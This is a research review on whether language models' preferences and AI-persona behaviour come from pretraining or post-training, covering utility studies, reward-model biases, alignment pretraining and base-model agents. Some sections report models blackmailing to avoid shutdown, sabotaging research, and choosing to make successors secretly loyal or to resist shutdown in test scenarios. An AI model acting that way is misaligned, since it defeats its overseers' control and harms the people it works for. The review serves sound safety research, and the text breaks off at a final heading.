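*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) varied the task itself, whereas changes such as typing errors and new labels still leave the model making a forced choice. The study presented eight post-trained models with 15 outcomes that bear on AI welfare, such as shutdown, deletion of weights and loss of memory between conversations, in five formats. One format used the forced-choice prompt from *Utility Engineering*, and another asked the model to predict which option it would choose. Two were "ramps", in which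 the model collects points until the stated penalty for doing so becomes too high. One ramp gave the penalty in numbers and the other in words. The fifth format asked directly how much of one outcome was worth how much of another.

Formats of the same kind gave similar results across the 15 outcomes. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the numerical and verbal ramps correlated at 0.86. Forced choice was almost uncorrelated with the numerical ramp (0.01) and weakly negatively correlated with the verbal ramp (−0.29). Hung cautions that a wording error in the verbal ramp could have produced the negative correlation, but the near-zero correlation does not involve that ramp.

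Hung also estimated how much of what distinguishes one model's ranking from another's depends on the format. The part that stayed the same across formats had a variance of 0.028, and the part that changed with them had a variance of 0.196. The format-dependent share is therefore

$$\frac{0.196}{0.196 + 0.028} \approx 87.6\%.$$

In simulated data with no format effect, the share was below 36.5% in 95% of runs. The estimate covers five models, because Claude, Llama and Hermes gave too many unusable answers. It also describes only the differences between models. If all five rank much of the list the same way, the format can easily account for most of the small differences that remain. Still, a fitted utility function seems to describe how a model answers one kind of question, and researchers need other evidence before treating it as a goal that the model would pursue elsewhere.

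### Two models from one base

Hung included Meta's Llama 3.1-70B Instruct and Nous Research's Hermes, which have the same base weights but different post-training, to separate the influence of the base from that of post-training. If the base determined a model's preferences, the two models should rank the 15 outcomes similarly, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.05. Llama's ranking correlated much more strongly with those of models with unrelated weights, such as DeepSeek (0.60) and GPT (0.57).

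The Hermes data are poor, which weakens this as evidence that preferences come from post-training. Only 37.1% of Hermes's answers were usable, and about a third of its responses hit the length limit. Its ranking correlated weakly with every other model's, never above 0.26, as we would expect if much of it were noise. The rankings also cover only 15 outcomes. If we treat these as independent, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so moderate agreement between the two models remains possible. Hung accepts that the result is consistent with the post-training explanation but does not establish it.

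Better data would still not show whether the base model had preferences, because both models tested are post-trained. A reliable correlation near zero would show that two kinds of post-training can lead to different preferences from the same base model. That base model might have had preferences that one company's training kept and the other's replaced, or that both replaced, or it might have had none. Only testing the base model directly could distinguish these cases, and it would probably have trouble with the formats.

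### A lean inherited from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found value biases in reward models that come from the base model. Developers normally make a reward model by training an existing language model further, so it might keep some of the original model's leanings.

The researchers asked 10 leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used a dictionary, compiled by psychologists, of words about agency (individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. When the question was about the worst thing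 ever, these differences reversed.

To look for the source, Christian and colleagues tested the pretrained base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. For each question, they ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by the probability each model assigned them as the next word. The same split appeared, including the reversal for questions about the worst thing. The method suits base models because it uses no option letters, so a habit of answering "A" cannot affect the result. The reversal also rules out the simplest explanation, that one model gives communion words a higher probability whatever the question.

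However, the evidence comes from only two small base models, and the 54 questions were close rewordings of two questions, so they are far from 54 independent tests. A difference in probabilities may also reflect the kind of author each model predicts. A model trained on more self-help pages than political essays could well predict "love" where another predicts "freedom".

Christian and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned versions over their whole shared vocabulary. The obvious measure is the log ratio of a word's probabilities in the two models, $\log q - \log p$, but it gives huge scores to junk words that neither model would ever write. They therefore weighted the ratio by the word's average probability:

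$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p).$$

A word whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 scores about 0.44, while one that rises from a billionth to a millionth scores almost nothing. Between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" leaned most toward Llama and "Love" leaned most toward Gemma, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

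Finally, they trained their own reward models from different starting models, using the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of the gap took around 100,000 preferences. A reward model built on Qwen, which favored communion even more than Gemma did, still differed from the Llama one with the most data tried.

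This experiment does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the reward models started from instruction-tuned versions. Any preference that Meta or Google had introduced through instruction tuning would also have carried over to the reward models. The evidence for a link to pretraining comes from the word probabilities of the two base models.

A base model can leave a lasting bias in the models trained from it, even if those models rank outcomes very differently. Suppose a model's score for an outcome is the sum of a part from its base and an unrelated part from its post-training, and the base part accounts for a tenth of the variance. The scores of two models that share a base would then correlate at only 0.1. Researchers could still detect the base's contribution by keeping the post-training data the same and averaging over many words. Christian and colleagues did roughly this when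 they varied the base model and held the preference data fixed, whereas Hung held the base fixed and compared different post-training.

The subject matter also differs. Love and freedom are common topics in any large collection of text, while a company has obvious reasons to train its assistant's answers about being shut down. Pretraining text about AI may also affect those answers, but post-training has more opportunity to override its influence. Because reward models help shape chat models, a tendency from pretraining could enter a second time through the reward, so a preference that seems to come from post-training could still partly reflect pretraining.

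### Coherence at different checkpoints

The most direct way to find out when coherence appears would be to fit utilities to one model at every stage of its training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, although they were studying how to give models new beliefs or habits by training them on made-up documents, and how much this damaged everything else.

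Researchers usually train the post-trained model directly on the documents. Nutter and colleagues tried an alternative they call grafting. They trained the base model on the documents, then added the resulting weight changes to the post-trained model.

To measure preferences, the researchers asked for 12,500 comparisons among 500 items and fitted a Thurstonian model with every variance set to 1. Their score is the average of $|2P(x \succ y) - 1|$ over all pairs, multiplied by 100. It is 0 if every fitted probability is 0.5 and 100 if every one is 0 or 1. A utility gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.76, so a pair with that gap contributes 52. Because they randomized the order of the items, a language model that always answered "A" would score near 0.

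| Model | No new documents | Documents learned by a post-trained checkpoint | Documents learned before post-training, then grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-14B (official release) | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| OLMo-3-32B Instruct | 61.3 | 31.9–44.2 | 63.4 |
| OLMo-3-32B Think | 33.2 | 18.0–21.6 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base with light instruction tuning | 17.6 | 10.8 | 14.3 |

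The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are the most useful here because their developers release checkpoints from every stage of training. Nutter and colleagues trained a separate update on each of four checkpoints, taken before post-training, after SFT, after DPO and at the end of post-training. Only the update trained before post-training left preferences intact. It changed the score at the SFT and DPO checkpoints by between 0 and +2.9 points, while the other updates lowered it by 14 to 27 points.

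Nutter and colleagues suspect that directly learning the documents interferes with the post-training that made the model coherent. The results fit that explanation, but grafting also tended to install the new behavior more weakly, which may account for some of the reduction in damage. On the final OLMo Instruct model, the grafted update scored 42.4 out of 100 for the intended behavior, against 57.0 for the update trained on that model.

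None of these scores belongs to a bare base model, since the OLMo comparison starts at the SFT checkpoint. The closest is the model in the last row of the table, which the researchers made by training Qwen3-14B-Base on a little more ordinary pretraining text and then instruction-tuning it on about 200,000 examples. It scored 17.6, while the official release from the same base scored 65.3. This suggests that the base does not have firm preferences that any instruction tuning would bring out, and that much of the official model's score comes from its fuller post-training. But the lightly tuned model was also much worse at following instructions, so it may have had preferences that it could not express in this format.

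The OLMo Instruct and Think models start from the same checkpoint, yet Instruct scores nearly twice as high. Post-training must explain the gap, but it may not have done so by changing what the models prefer. The developers trained Think to reason at length before it answers, while the test measures the probabilities of an immediate answer. Nutter and colleagues suspect that this kind of mismatch distorted Think's results on their tests of belief, and it could have lowered its preference score too.

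### One ranking or several?

A Thurstonian model treats every inconsistency as noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that some inconsistencies have a structure that noise can't explain. For example, a model might rank three options A > B > C a third of the time, B > C > A another third, and C > A > B the rest. Each ranking would be coherent, but overall the model would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three.

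The study tested seven open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, which are post-trained reasoning models. It does not compare base models with their post-trained versions. Each of the four tasks had 50 items. Two tasks asked for judgments about which joke was funnier and whom a runaway car should hit. The other two had correct answers and covered the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes.

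If the choices came from a single ranking with equal noise on every item, a model that preferred A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C, at least as strongly as in either of the other two choices. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more often than such noise could explain, and they still did so when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and order of the options fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

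Breaking the rule does not by itself count against *Utility Engineering*, because Mazeika and colleagues let some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. If outcomes A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5, their formula gives A a 92% chance of beating B but only a 65% chance of beating C, which breaks the rule even though the outcomes have a single ranking. Their utility model cannot produce a full cycle like the one in GPT-OSS 20B, in which each option usually beats the next, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, whatever the variances.

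Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that allows several weighted rankings and found that it often predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking did. They report an effective number of rankings, which is 2 for two rankings of equal weight and about 1.4 for a 90/10 split. On the runaway-car dilemmas, this number was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for the pooled choices of many people.

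They suggest that a model holds something like a parliament of perspectives, taken from the millions of people who wrote its pretraining text and from those who judged its responses in post-training. The factual tasks make this harder to accept as a general explanation. OLMo 3 7B needed 4.9 rankings for the populations of American cities, and competing values are not a plausible explanation for that. It may have used different rules of thumb for different pairs, such as a city's fame for one and its state for another, and the same could be true of some moral choices.

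If the perspectives come mainly from pretraining, a base model should have at least as many rankings as the chat model made from it, and post-training might reduce the number by narrowing the model to one character. Comparing the seven models with each other cannot test this, because they differ in pretraining as well as post-training.

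## How pretraining text shapes the way base models portray AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a set of models from scratch and varied the material about AI in the pretraining text. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of this material, because they usually differ in size and post-training too. The material had a large effect on which actions the base models chose when the prompt told them that they were an AI, so pretraining can shape such choices before any post-training. But a change in the AI character that a network predicts would explain the results at least as well as a change in the network's own goals.

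### The same corpus with different text about AI

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents in a final stage of pretraining called midtraining. This stage included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions so that the models would know the format of the test. They were still base models, but practicing on these questions should have reduced their trouble with answer formats.

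One model trained on the unfiltered text. For another, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI companies, technical AI terms or fictional villains such as HAL 9000, along with any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". This filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents, which the researchers replaced with others from the same corpus. Two more models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

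Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 scenarios from published material on AI safety, each with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The harmful option usually has some instrumental appeal, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. The researchers began each prompt by telling the base model that it was an AI, and they averaged the answers over four wordings and both orders of the options.

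The synthetic documents covered the same situations as the 2,671 scenarios based on articles, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model chose the harmful option. The last column shows results for the post-trained versions, which were given the system prompt "You are an AI assistant."

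| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model, article scenarios | Base model, textbook scenarios | After SFT and DPO, article scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 |
| Well-behaved AIs added in midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 20.2 |
| Well-behaved AIs added after midtraining | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14.4 |
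| Misbehaving AIs added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Misbehaving AIs added in midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 46.8 |
| Misbehaving AIs added after midtraining | 73.5 | 67.9 | 47.5 |

Documents about well-behaved AIs cut the rate from 45% to 9%. They worked just as well on the textbook scenarios, so the base model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. But it did not have to generalize far, because those scenarios had the same format and covered similar dangers. In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues added a kind AI companion to old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, and these stories helped much less than the targeted documents.

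The effect of filtering is harder to interpret. A model whose answers didn't depend on what the options said would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% could reflect insensitivity to the options as well as a tendency to predict that AIs misbehave. This model also had the strongest option bias of the base models tested. But option bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap between its 45% and the filtered model's 31%. For that, the unfiltered model would have to ignore the content of about 72% of the scenarios. If it always chose the same position in those, it would choose that position about 86% of the time overall, but with most of the prompts, the base models chose each position between 40% and 60% of the time.

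Tice and colleagues also tested finished models from other developers. With the same system prompt as in the last column, Llama-2 7B chose the harmful option in 30% of the article scenarios and OLMo-3 7B in 14%. These two models differ in so many ways that the text about AI in their training data may have had nothing to do with the gap. The experimental models are easier to compare because they shared an architecture, nearly all their training text and, later, their post-training.

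The control was imperfect because the researchers could afford only one training run per corpus, and the models with synthetic documents throughout training also received their text in a different order. Chance or ordering is unlikely to explain the 36-point fall, but either could explain the six-point rise from adding documents about misbehaving AIs throughout training, especially since that rise nearly vanished on the textbook scenarios.

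### What survived SFT and DPO

The models then went through identical post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 pairs of responses. Before post-training, the gap between the unfiltered model and the one pretrained throughout on text about well-behaved AIs was 36 points. Afterward, it was 29 points (81% of the original gap) with the system prompt used in the table and 22 points (61%) when the prompt did not mention AI. The benefit of filtering shrank proportionally more, from 14 points to between 4 and 10.

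So much of the difference survived partly because the post-training did not target these scenarios. Its safety examples mostly taught the models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests and included little about AIs that deceive their developers or seek power. The post-training also included no RLVR. A company that trained directly against such behavior might well remove more of the difference.

The figure for the model whose training text included misbehaving AIs throughout fell from 51% to 27%, well below that of the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen many examples of a bad behavior may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. The result counts against the idea that models end up copying whichever AIs are most common in their training text.

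Adding the documents only in midtraining, roughly the last tenth of pretraining, took about a tenth as many synthetic tokens and changed the base models more than adding them throughout. The effect of the documents about well-behaved AIs then faded more in post-training, and the rate rose from 6% to 20%. Across the four system prompts, adding the documents late still achieved between half and four-fifths of the reduction from adding them throughout.

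The most extreme base-model scores came from training on another billion tokens after midtraining, half of them synthetic. Because the synthetic documents were far more concentrated as well as later in training, timing alone may not explain their effect. But this extra training was less than 0.2% of the total, and it could move the same base model's score from 45% to either 1% or 74%. Any tendency on these questions that the model had gained from pretraining was therefore weak.

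The post-trained models were more stable. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues found that the models' rates stayed close to their post-training levels after about 730 million tokens of further Python and multiple-choice training. The first announcement of the work had reported that harmless further training moved the rates back toward their levels at the end of midtraining, but Tice and colleagues no longer found this in the paper.

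### A different goal or a different character?

Tice and colleagues say their scenarios measure how a model predicts an "AI assistant" persona will behave. A good predictor trained on millions of documents about well-behaved AIs should expect the next AI to behave well too, which can explain the lower scores even if the model has not acquired a new goal.

A check on the test itself showed that the prompt alone can greatly change a model's score. GPT-5.2, a post-trained model, chose the harmful option less than 1% of the time when the system prompt described a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when the prompt asked what a misaligned AI would choose. GPT-5.2 was following instructions in both cases, so the scores reflect which AI it was portraying and are weak evidence of what it would pursue itself.

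Further training could also undo the good behavior. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the four main models on narrow sets of bad advice, such as dangerous medical tips, and all four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained throughout on text about well-behaved AIs. A model with a firmly held goal should have been somewhat resistant to this change, although the fine-tuning may have replaced an earlier goal.

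A better way to distinguish the two explanations would be to replace the AI with a human employee in the same scenarios. If the synthetic documents had changed only the model's picture of AIs, its predictions about the human should hardly change. Tice and colleagues ran a related test using stories about a virtuous entity with a placeholder name. When the prompt told the base model that it was this entity, it chose the harmful option less often than the unfiltered model did. But that base model had trained on filtered text, which lowers the rate anyway, so the stories may not have caused the difference.

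Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that values from pretraining can belong to a character. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. In each comment, a narrator judged the preceding text by a written set of values. They then post-trained the models using only supervised fine-tuning, on answers in which the assistant reflected on its values in the same way. On moral dilemmas the comments did not target, the larger post-trained model chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without the comments.

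This advantage appeared only when the SFT answers matched the narrator. With ordinary answers to the same requests, the values from pretraining did not carry over to the dilemmas. That makes sense if pretraining had taught the network to write one more character, which SFT then had to connect with the assistant. If the network had adopted the values as its own, the style of the SFT answers should have mattered less. Minder and colleagues read their results as support for the persona selection model.

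Adding the comments only in midtraining did not reduce risky choices at all, which conflicts with Tice and colleagues' results on timing. The difference between the two kinds of text may explain this. Tice and colleagues' documents showed AIs making choices much like those in the test, so a model could apply them almost directly. The narrator's comments were about ordinary web pages, so a model would have had to learn something more general from them to do better on dilemmas about AI.

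The internal activity of base models also suggests that they represent characters' traits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B continue texts about a character called Alex, who was cruel in some descriptions and harmless in others. For each checkpoint, they subtracted the network's average internal activity in the harmless case from that in the cruel case. Adding this difference to the network's activity while it wrote about something else made the new text crueler. The method worked from 0.22% of the way through pretraining, and differences taken from base checkpoints also worked on the post-trained model. A base model thus has a usable representation of cruelty very early in pretraining, but it took a description of a cruel Alex or a change to the network's internal activity to make it write cruel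 text.

### Moral judgments in ordinary base models

None of these experiments shows how an ordinary base model would portray an AI if nobody had altered its training text. *Are base models aligned by default?* is an exploratory test of this, which its author ran over a weekend on Qwen3 base models. It has 28 scenarios in which a user asks for something dubious, such as a phishing email, and each prompt ends with "I would choose to". The author took the 20 most probable next tokens and compared the probability of refusing verbs, such as "decline", with that of helping verbs, such as "draft":

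$$\text{pro-social share} = \frac{p(\text{refusing verbs})}{p(\text{refusing verbs}) + p(\text{helping verbs})}.$$

The share rose steadily with model size, from 0.37 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.76 at 14 billion. The probability of refusing verbs rose from 5.2% to 11.5%, while that of helping verbs fell from 10.7% to 3.5%, so the share's rise isn't just an artifact of taking a ratio.

However, the classified verbs held only about 14% to 25% of the probability of the top 20 tokens. Much of the rest went to punctuation, blanks, and words such as "do" and "respond", which could lead to either kind of answer. The word lists also varied by scenario, which could change a score. The largest model got a perfect 1.00 for a request to write an essay with fake citations, even though "write" was more probable than "refuse" (about 9% against 7%), because "write" was not on that scenario's list of helping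 verbs. Counting it would lower the score to about 0.55, but that might be unfair too, since the sentence could have continued with an offer to write the essay honestly.

Instruction contamination may also have caused the trend. "A user asks me to" is a natural way to introduce a chatbot's task, and chatbots often refuse requests like these. If the Qwen3 pretraining text contained chatbot transcripts, larger models may simply have learned better how assistants answer. The completions also depended heavily on the character in the prompt. In the largest model, the pro-social share was 0.81 lower after "As an immoral person" than after "As a moral person".

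That base models know a good deal about morality is easier to establish. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested four base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, has a base model label a set of moral claims as true or false without any human answers to copy. It starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels to raise the score

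$$\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labeled claims}),$$

where $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ its label, while avoiding contradictions. A label scores well if the model could have guessed it from the rest, so the search favors labels that all follow one idea the model already has.

On 2,024 everyday moral judgments, these labels agreed with people's answers at least 81% of the time for every model. When asked directly, Llama-3.1-8B scored barely above chance, and its chat version scored only about 8 points higher. The method raised Mistral-7B's score from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two outcomes was more pleasant. In a test of whether models affirm human rights equally for different social groups, the average error rate was 12% for base models, 10% for chat models and 4% with the new method.

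A base model can answer a direct question poorly even when it has knowledge that a better method would bring out. But a model could know what people approve of whatever its goals, or without having any, and labeling claims does not test whether it would act on the labels. The model may also have seen some of the test items during pretraining, since they came from public datasets.

### Did misconduct in agent tests come from pretraining?

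Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed people in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. Alignment training might have rewarded such behavior by accident, or the behavior might have spread from other post-training, such as training for capabilities. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the tests had the model act as an agent with tools.

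In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude, and much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name. The network was the same in both cases, so the difference seems to come from the character the model was playing, with safety training affecting mainly the character named Claude.

In another experiment, researchers changed the expectations from pretraining more directly by training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that followed Anthropic's written principles. After general SFT, it misbehaved less than a model that had received only the SFT, although the stories did not target the test scenarios. A larger set of stories and documents about the principles reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a similar transfer in two already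 post-trained models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6. After fine-tuning on stories in which helpers turned harmful when insulted, the assistant did the same in ordinary conversations.

These results show that stories about AI can change how an assistant behaves, but they do not prove what caused the misbehavior, because good stories could also offset a tendency that came from reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues respond that misbehavior fell during reinforcement learning even in a model that had not trained on the stories, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning were the source. But those runs used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so they could not show what training on coding or other capabilities had contributed to Claude 4's behavior.

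Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, adds that a scaled-down version of its alignment training only slightly reduced misconduct in a smaller model. This is consistent with the tendency existing before that training began. But the published rates come from models with at least some chat training, so the role of pretraining is still an inference. Measuring it directly would require a base model to read the emails and use the tools without first being trained as an assistant.

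## Prompting a base model to follow instructions and act

A base model can read messages and use tools without any training as an assistant, as long as the prompt makes this the most likely continuation. A few examples in the prompt are often enough. But much of what looks like pursuing a task comes from the prompt and the program that runs the model.

In an informal experiment with Llama-3-8B, the experimenter repeatedly fed the base model's output back to it as the next prompt. About 20 rounds starting from an empty prompt, and about 20 starting from a single token, produced no structured text. When the prompt began "You are a helpful assistant", the model did write about a role, but it mostly repeated that line and then drifted into statements such as "I will fire my entire staff." The experimenter tested only one small model and searched for goal-like language with crude keyword patterns.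 Still, the result is what we would expect, since an empty prompt contains no information about who is writing or why.

### Three examples in the prompt

Lin and colleagues, who compared base and chat models token by token, also designed a prompt called URIAL that gets a base model to answer like an assistant. The prompt is about 1,000 tokens long and contains a short description of a helpful and honest assistant, followed by three sample requests with answers. The user's request comes next in the same format, so the most likely continuation is another answer. In one sample, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant sympathizes, declines and suggests something more constructive.

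GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Llama-2-70b averaged 3.33 with only a plain template around the request and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of the post-trained Llama-2-70b-chat. Mistral-7b with URIAL also scored higher than its instruction-tuned version, 4.63 to 4.44, but Llama-2-7b with URIAL scored slightly lower than its chat version.

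Style accounts for a good part of the gain. With ordinary sample answers and no description of the assistant, Llama-2-7b averaged 3.18, compared with 4.33 for URIAL. Lin and colleagues had rewritten URIAL's sample answers in ChatGPT's style, with numbered lists and a friendly summary, so the prompt carried over some of the effects of ChatGPT's post-training. The safety score of Llama-2-7b rose from 1.57 to 4.29. A description of the assistant and one sample refusal were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests without any change to its weights, so such refusals are not necessarily a sign of values.

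### Training on answers without questions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed the requests from instruction tuning. Instead of minimizing $-\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction})$, they minimized

$$-\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{empty text})$$

over 1,030 examples. The model therefore learned what good responses look like but received no information about which request each one answered.

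An AI judge then compared the results with those of the same base model after normal instruction tuning. The response-trained Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of its comparisons, and the untouched base model won 2.4%. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The figures for OLMo-7B were 43.7% and 4.7%.

The likely reason is that base models already associate requests with fitting responses. Given an instruction, Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the right response than to a good response to another instruction 80.4% of the time. After instruction tuning, it did so 77.4% of the time, so the training had not improved this ability. A base model asked for a tiramisu recipe may well assign a higher probability to a real recipe than to an essay on taxes, but a higher probability still to another request, perhaps for a cake recipe. Training on responses makes all responses more probable, and the model's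 existing associations then lead it to the right one.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained models only to write poems from titles, and these models could still produce recipes and biographies. The poetry-trained Llama-2-7B won 22.9% of its comparisons, while training on chess games did not help Llama-2-7B at all. In a final test, the researchers left the base model's weights unchanged and multiplied its word probabilities by those of a small program with three rules. The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the text, penalized repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words, including "I" and "should". This combination won 24.4% of its comparisons, although none of the rules describes how to carry out a request.

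*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) found much the same in newer base models. Human raters accepted 90% of the responses from Gemma-2-9B and 84% from Gemma-2-2B after the models were trained on responses alone. When the training responses included some refusals, the models also learned to refuse unsafe requests, even though they saw no such requests in training. Normal instruction tuning, which pairs requests with responses, still worked better on a test that breaks each request into separate requirements. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after instruction tuning and 69% after training on responses alone.

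These results suggest that following an instruction is a small step from predicting text. They don't show that a base model will pursue a goal over time, because each test ends after one response. A model doesn't need a goal to write a suitable recipe when asked, any more than it needs one to continue a poem.

### Adding a reward model while the text is being written

A more recent method also leaves the base model's weights alone but gives it far more help. In Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, the base model first writes four responses, and a separate reward model chooses the best as a starting draft. In each of 12 rounds, software cuts the draft at a random point and has the base model rewrite everything after the cut. The software keeps the new version if its score $S$ is at least as high as the old one's. Otherwise it keeps the new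 version with probability

$$e^{\beta(S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}})}, \qquad \beta = 3.5.$$

$S$ is measured in standard deviations of the first four scores. A version that scores half a standard deviation lower is therefore accepted about 17% of the time, and one that scores a full standard deviation lower about 3% of the time. If this process ran long enough, the probability of each response $y$ to prompt $x$ would become proportional to $p(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta S(y)}$, where $p$ is the base model's own probability. RLHF trains a model's weights toward a distribution of the same form, with $1/\beta$ as the coefficient of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. This method instead works on each piece of text and leaves the weights unchanged.

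The benefit varied widely between base models. On AlpacaEval, which tests responses to everyday requests, Qwen3-8B-Base's score rose from 8.8 to 44.5, but Llama-3-8B's rose only from 1.5 to 3.9. The reward model can only select from texts that the base model writes, so it helps little if hardly any of them attempt an answer. Results on mathematics problems fit this explanation. Only 3.2% of Llama-3-8B's outputs contained a final answer in the required format. The method raised this to 28.5% and raised accuracy from 1.6% to 4.2%.

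Qwen3-8B-Base depended less on the reward model. A method that only sharpens the base model's own probabilities raised its score to 29.2, more than half of the gain achieved with the reward model. The rest of the gain came from the reward model favoring good answers, and Qwen3-8B-Base would return to its old behavior as soon as the software stopped using the reward model.

### A loop of thoughts and actions

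*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google base model, to act over many steps. For the main experiments, the researchers did not train the model further. They wrote worked examples of people solving tasks and put them in the prompt. PaLM continued the text with a thought and an action, a program carried out the action and added the result to the text, and PaLM continued from there. A thought had no effect outside the text, but it became part of the input PaLM used to generate its next action.

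One of the worked examples, written by the researchers, is about finding the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. The first thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area and then find its elevation. The first search returns a description of mountain building in Colorado. The next thought is that this description doesn't mention the eastern sector, so the next action is to look up "eastern sector" in the article, which leads to the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns two regions, so another search specifies the one in the United States. That article gives a range of 1,800 to 7,000 feet, which the final action submits as the answer. After six examples like this, PaLM received a new question and had to search Wikipedia for the answer itself.

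The method answered 27.4% of such questions correctly, slightly fewer than PaLM did from memory (28.7%). It did much better in ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. The researchers tried six sets of examples on 134 games, and PaLM completed 57% on average and 71% with the best set. When they removed the thoughts from the examples, PaLM completed only 45% with the best set. A system trained on about 100,000 expert games for each type of task completed 37%. In a simulated online store, PaLM bought a product that met every requirement 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for expert shoppers.

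The thoughts influenced what PaLM did. In one failed game, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the model then completed the task. But PaLM sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Reasoning errors, a category that includes these loops, occurred in 47% of a sample of wrong answers to the Wikipedia questions. A system that was steadily pursuing an answer should have tried something else. Yao and colleagues suspect that always taking the most probable token contributed to the loops.

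The prompt and the surrounding program supply a large part of the agency in this setup:

- **Goal:** The prompt states the task, and the examples show somebody working on it until it is done.
- **Actions:** The researchers decide what the program can carry out. For the Wikipedia questions, the only options were to search, look up a phrase or submit an answer.
- **Loop:** The program calls the model again after every action and adds the real result to the text.
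- **Stopping rule:** The program stops when the model submits an answer or completes the task, or when it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

PaLM itself chose each action in light of earlier results, which is a substantial part of multi-step action. The experiments don't show that it would have kept working toward the goal if the examples had shown people losing interest halfway through. A good predictor would probably have stopped at that point too. The same distinction between what the prompt supplies and what the model contributes applies when researchers put GPT-4-Base in charge of a country in a simulated international crisis.

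### Planning without feedback

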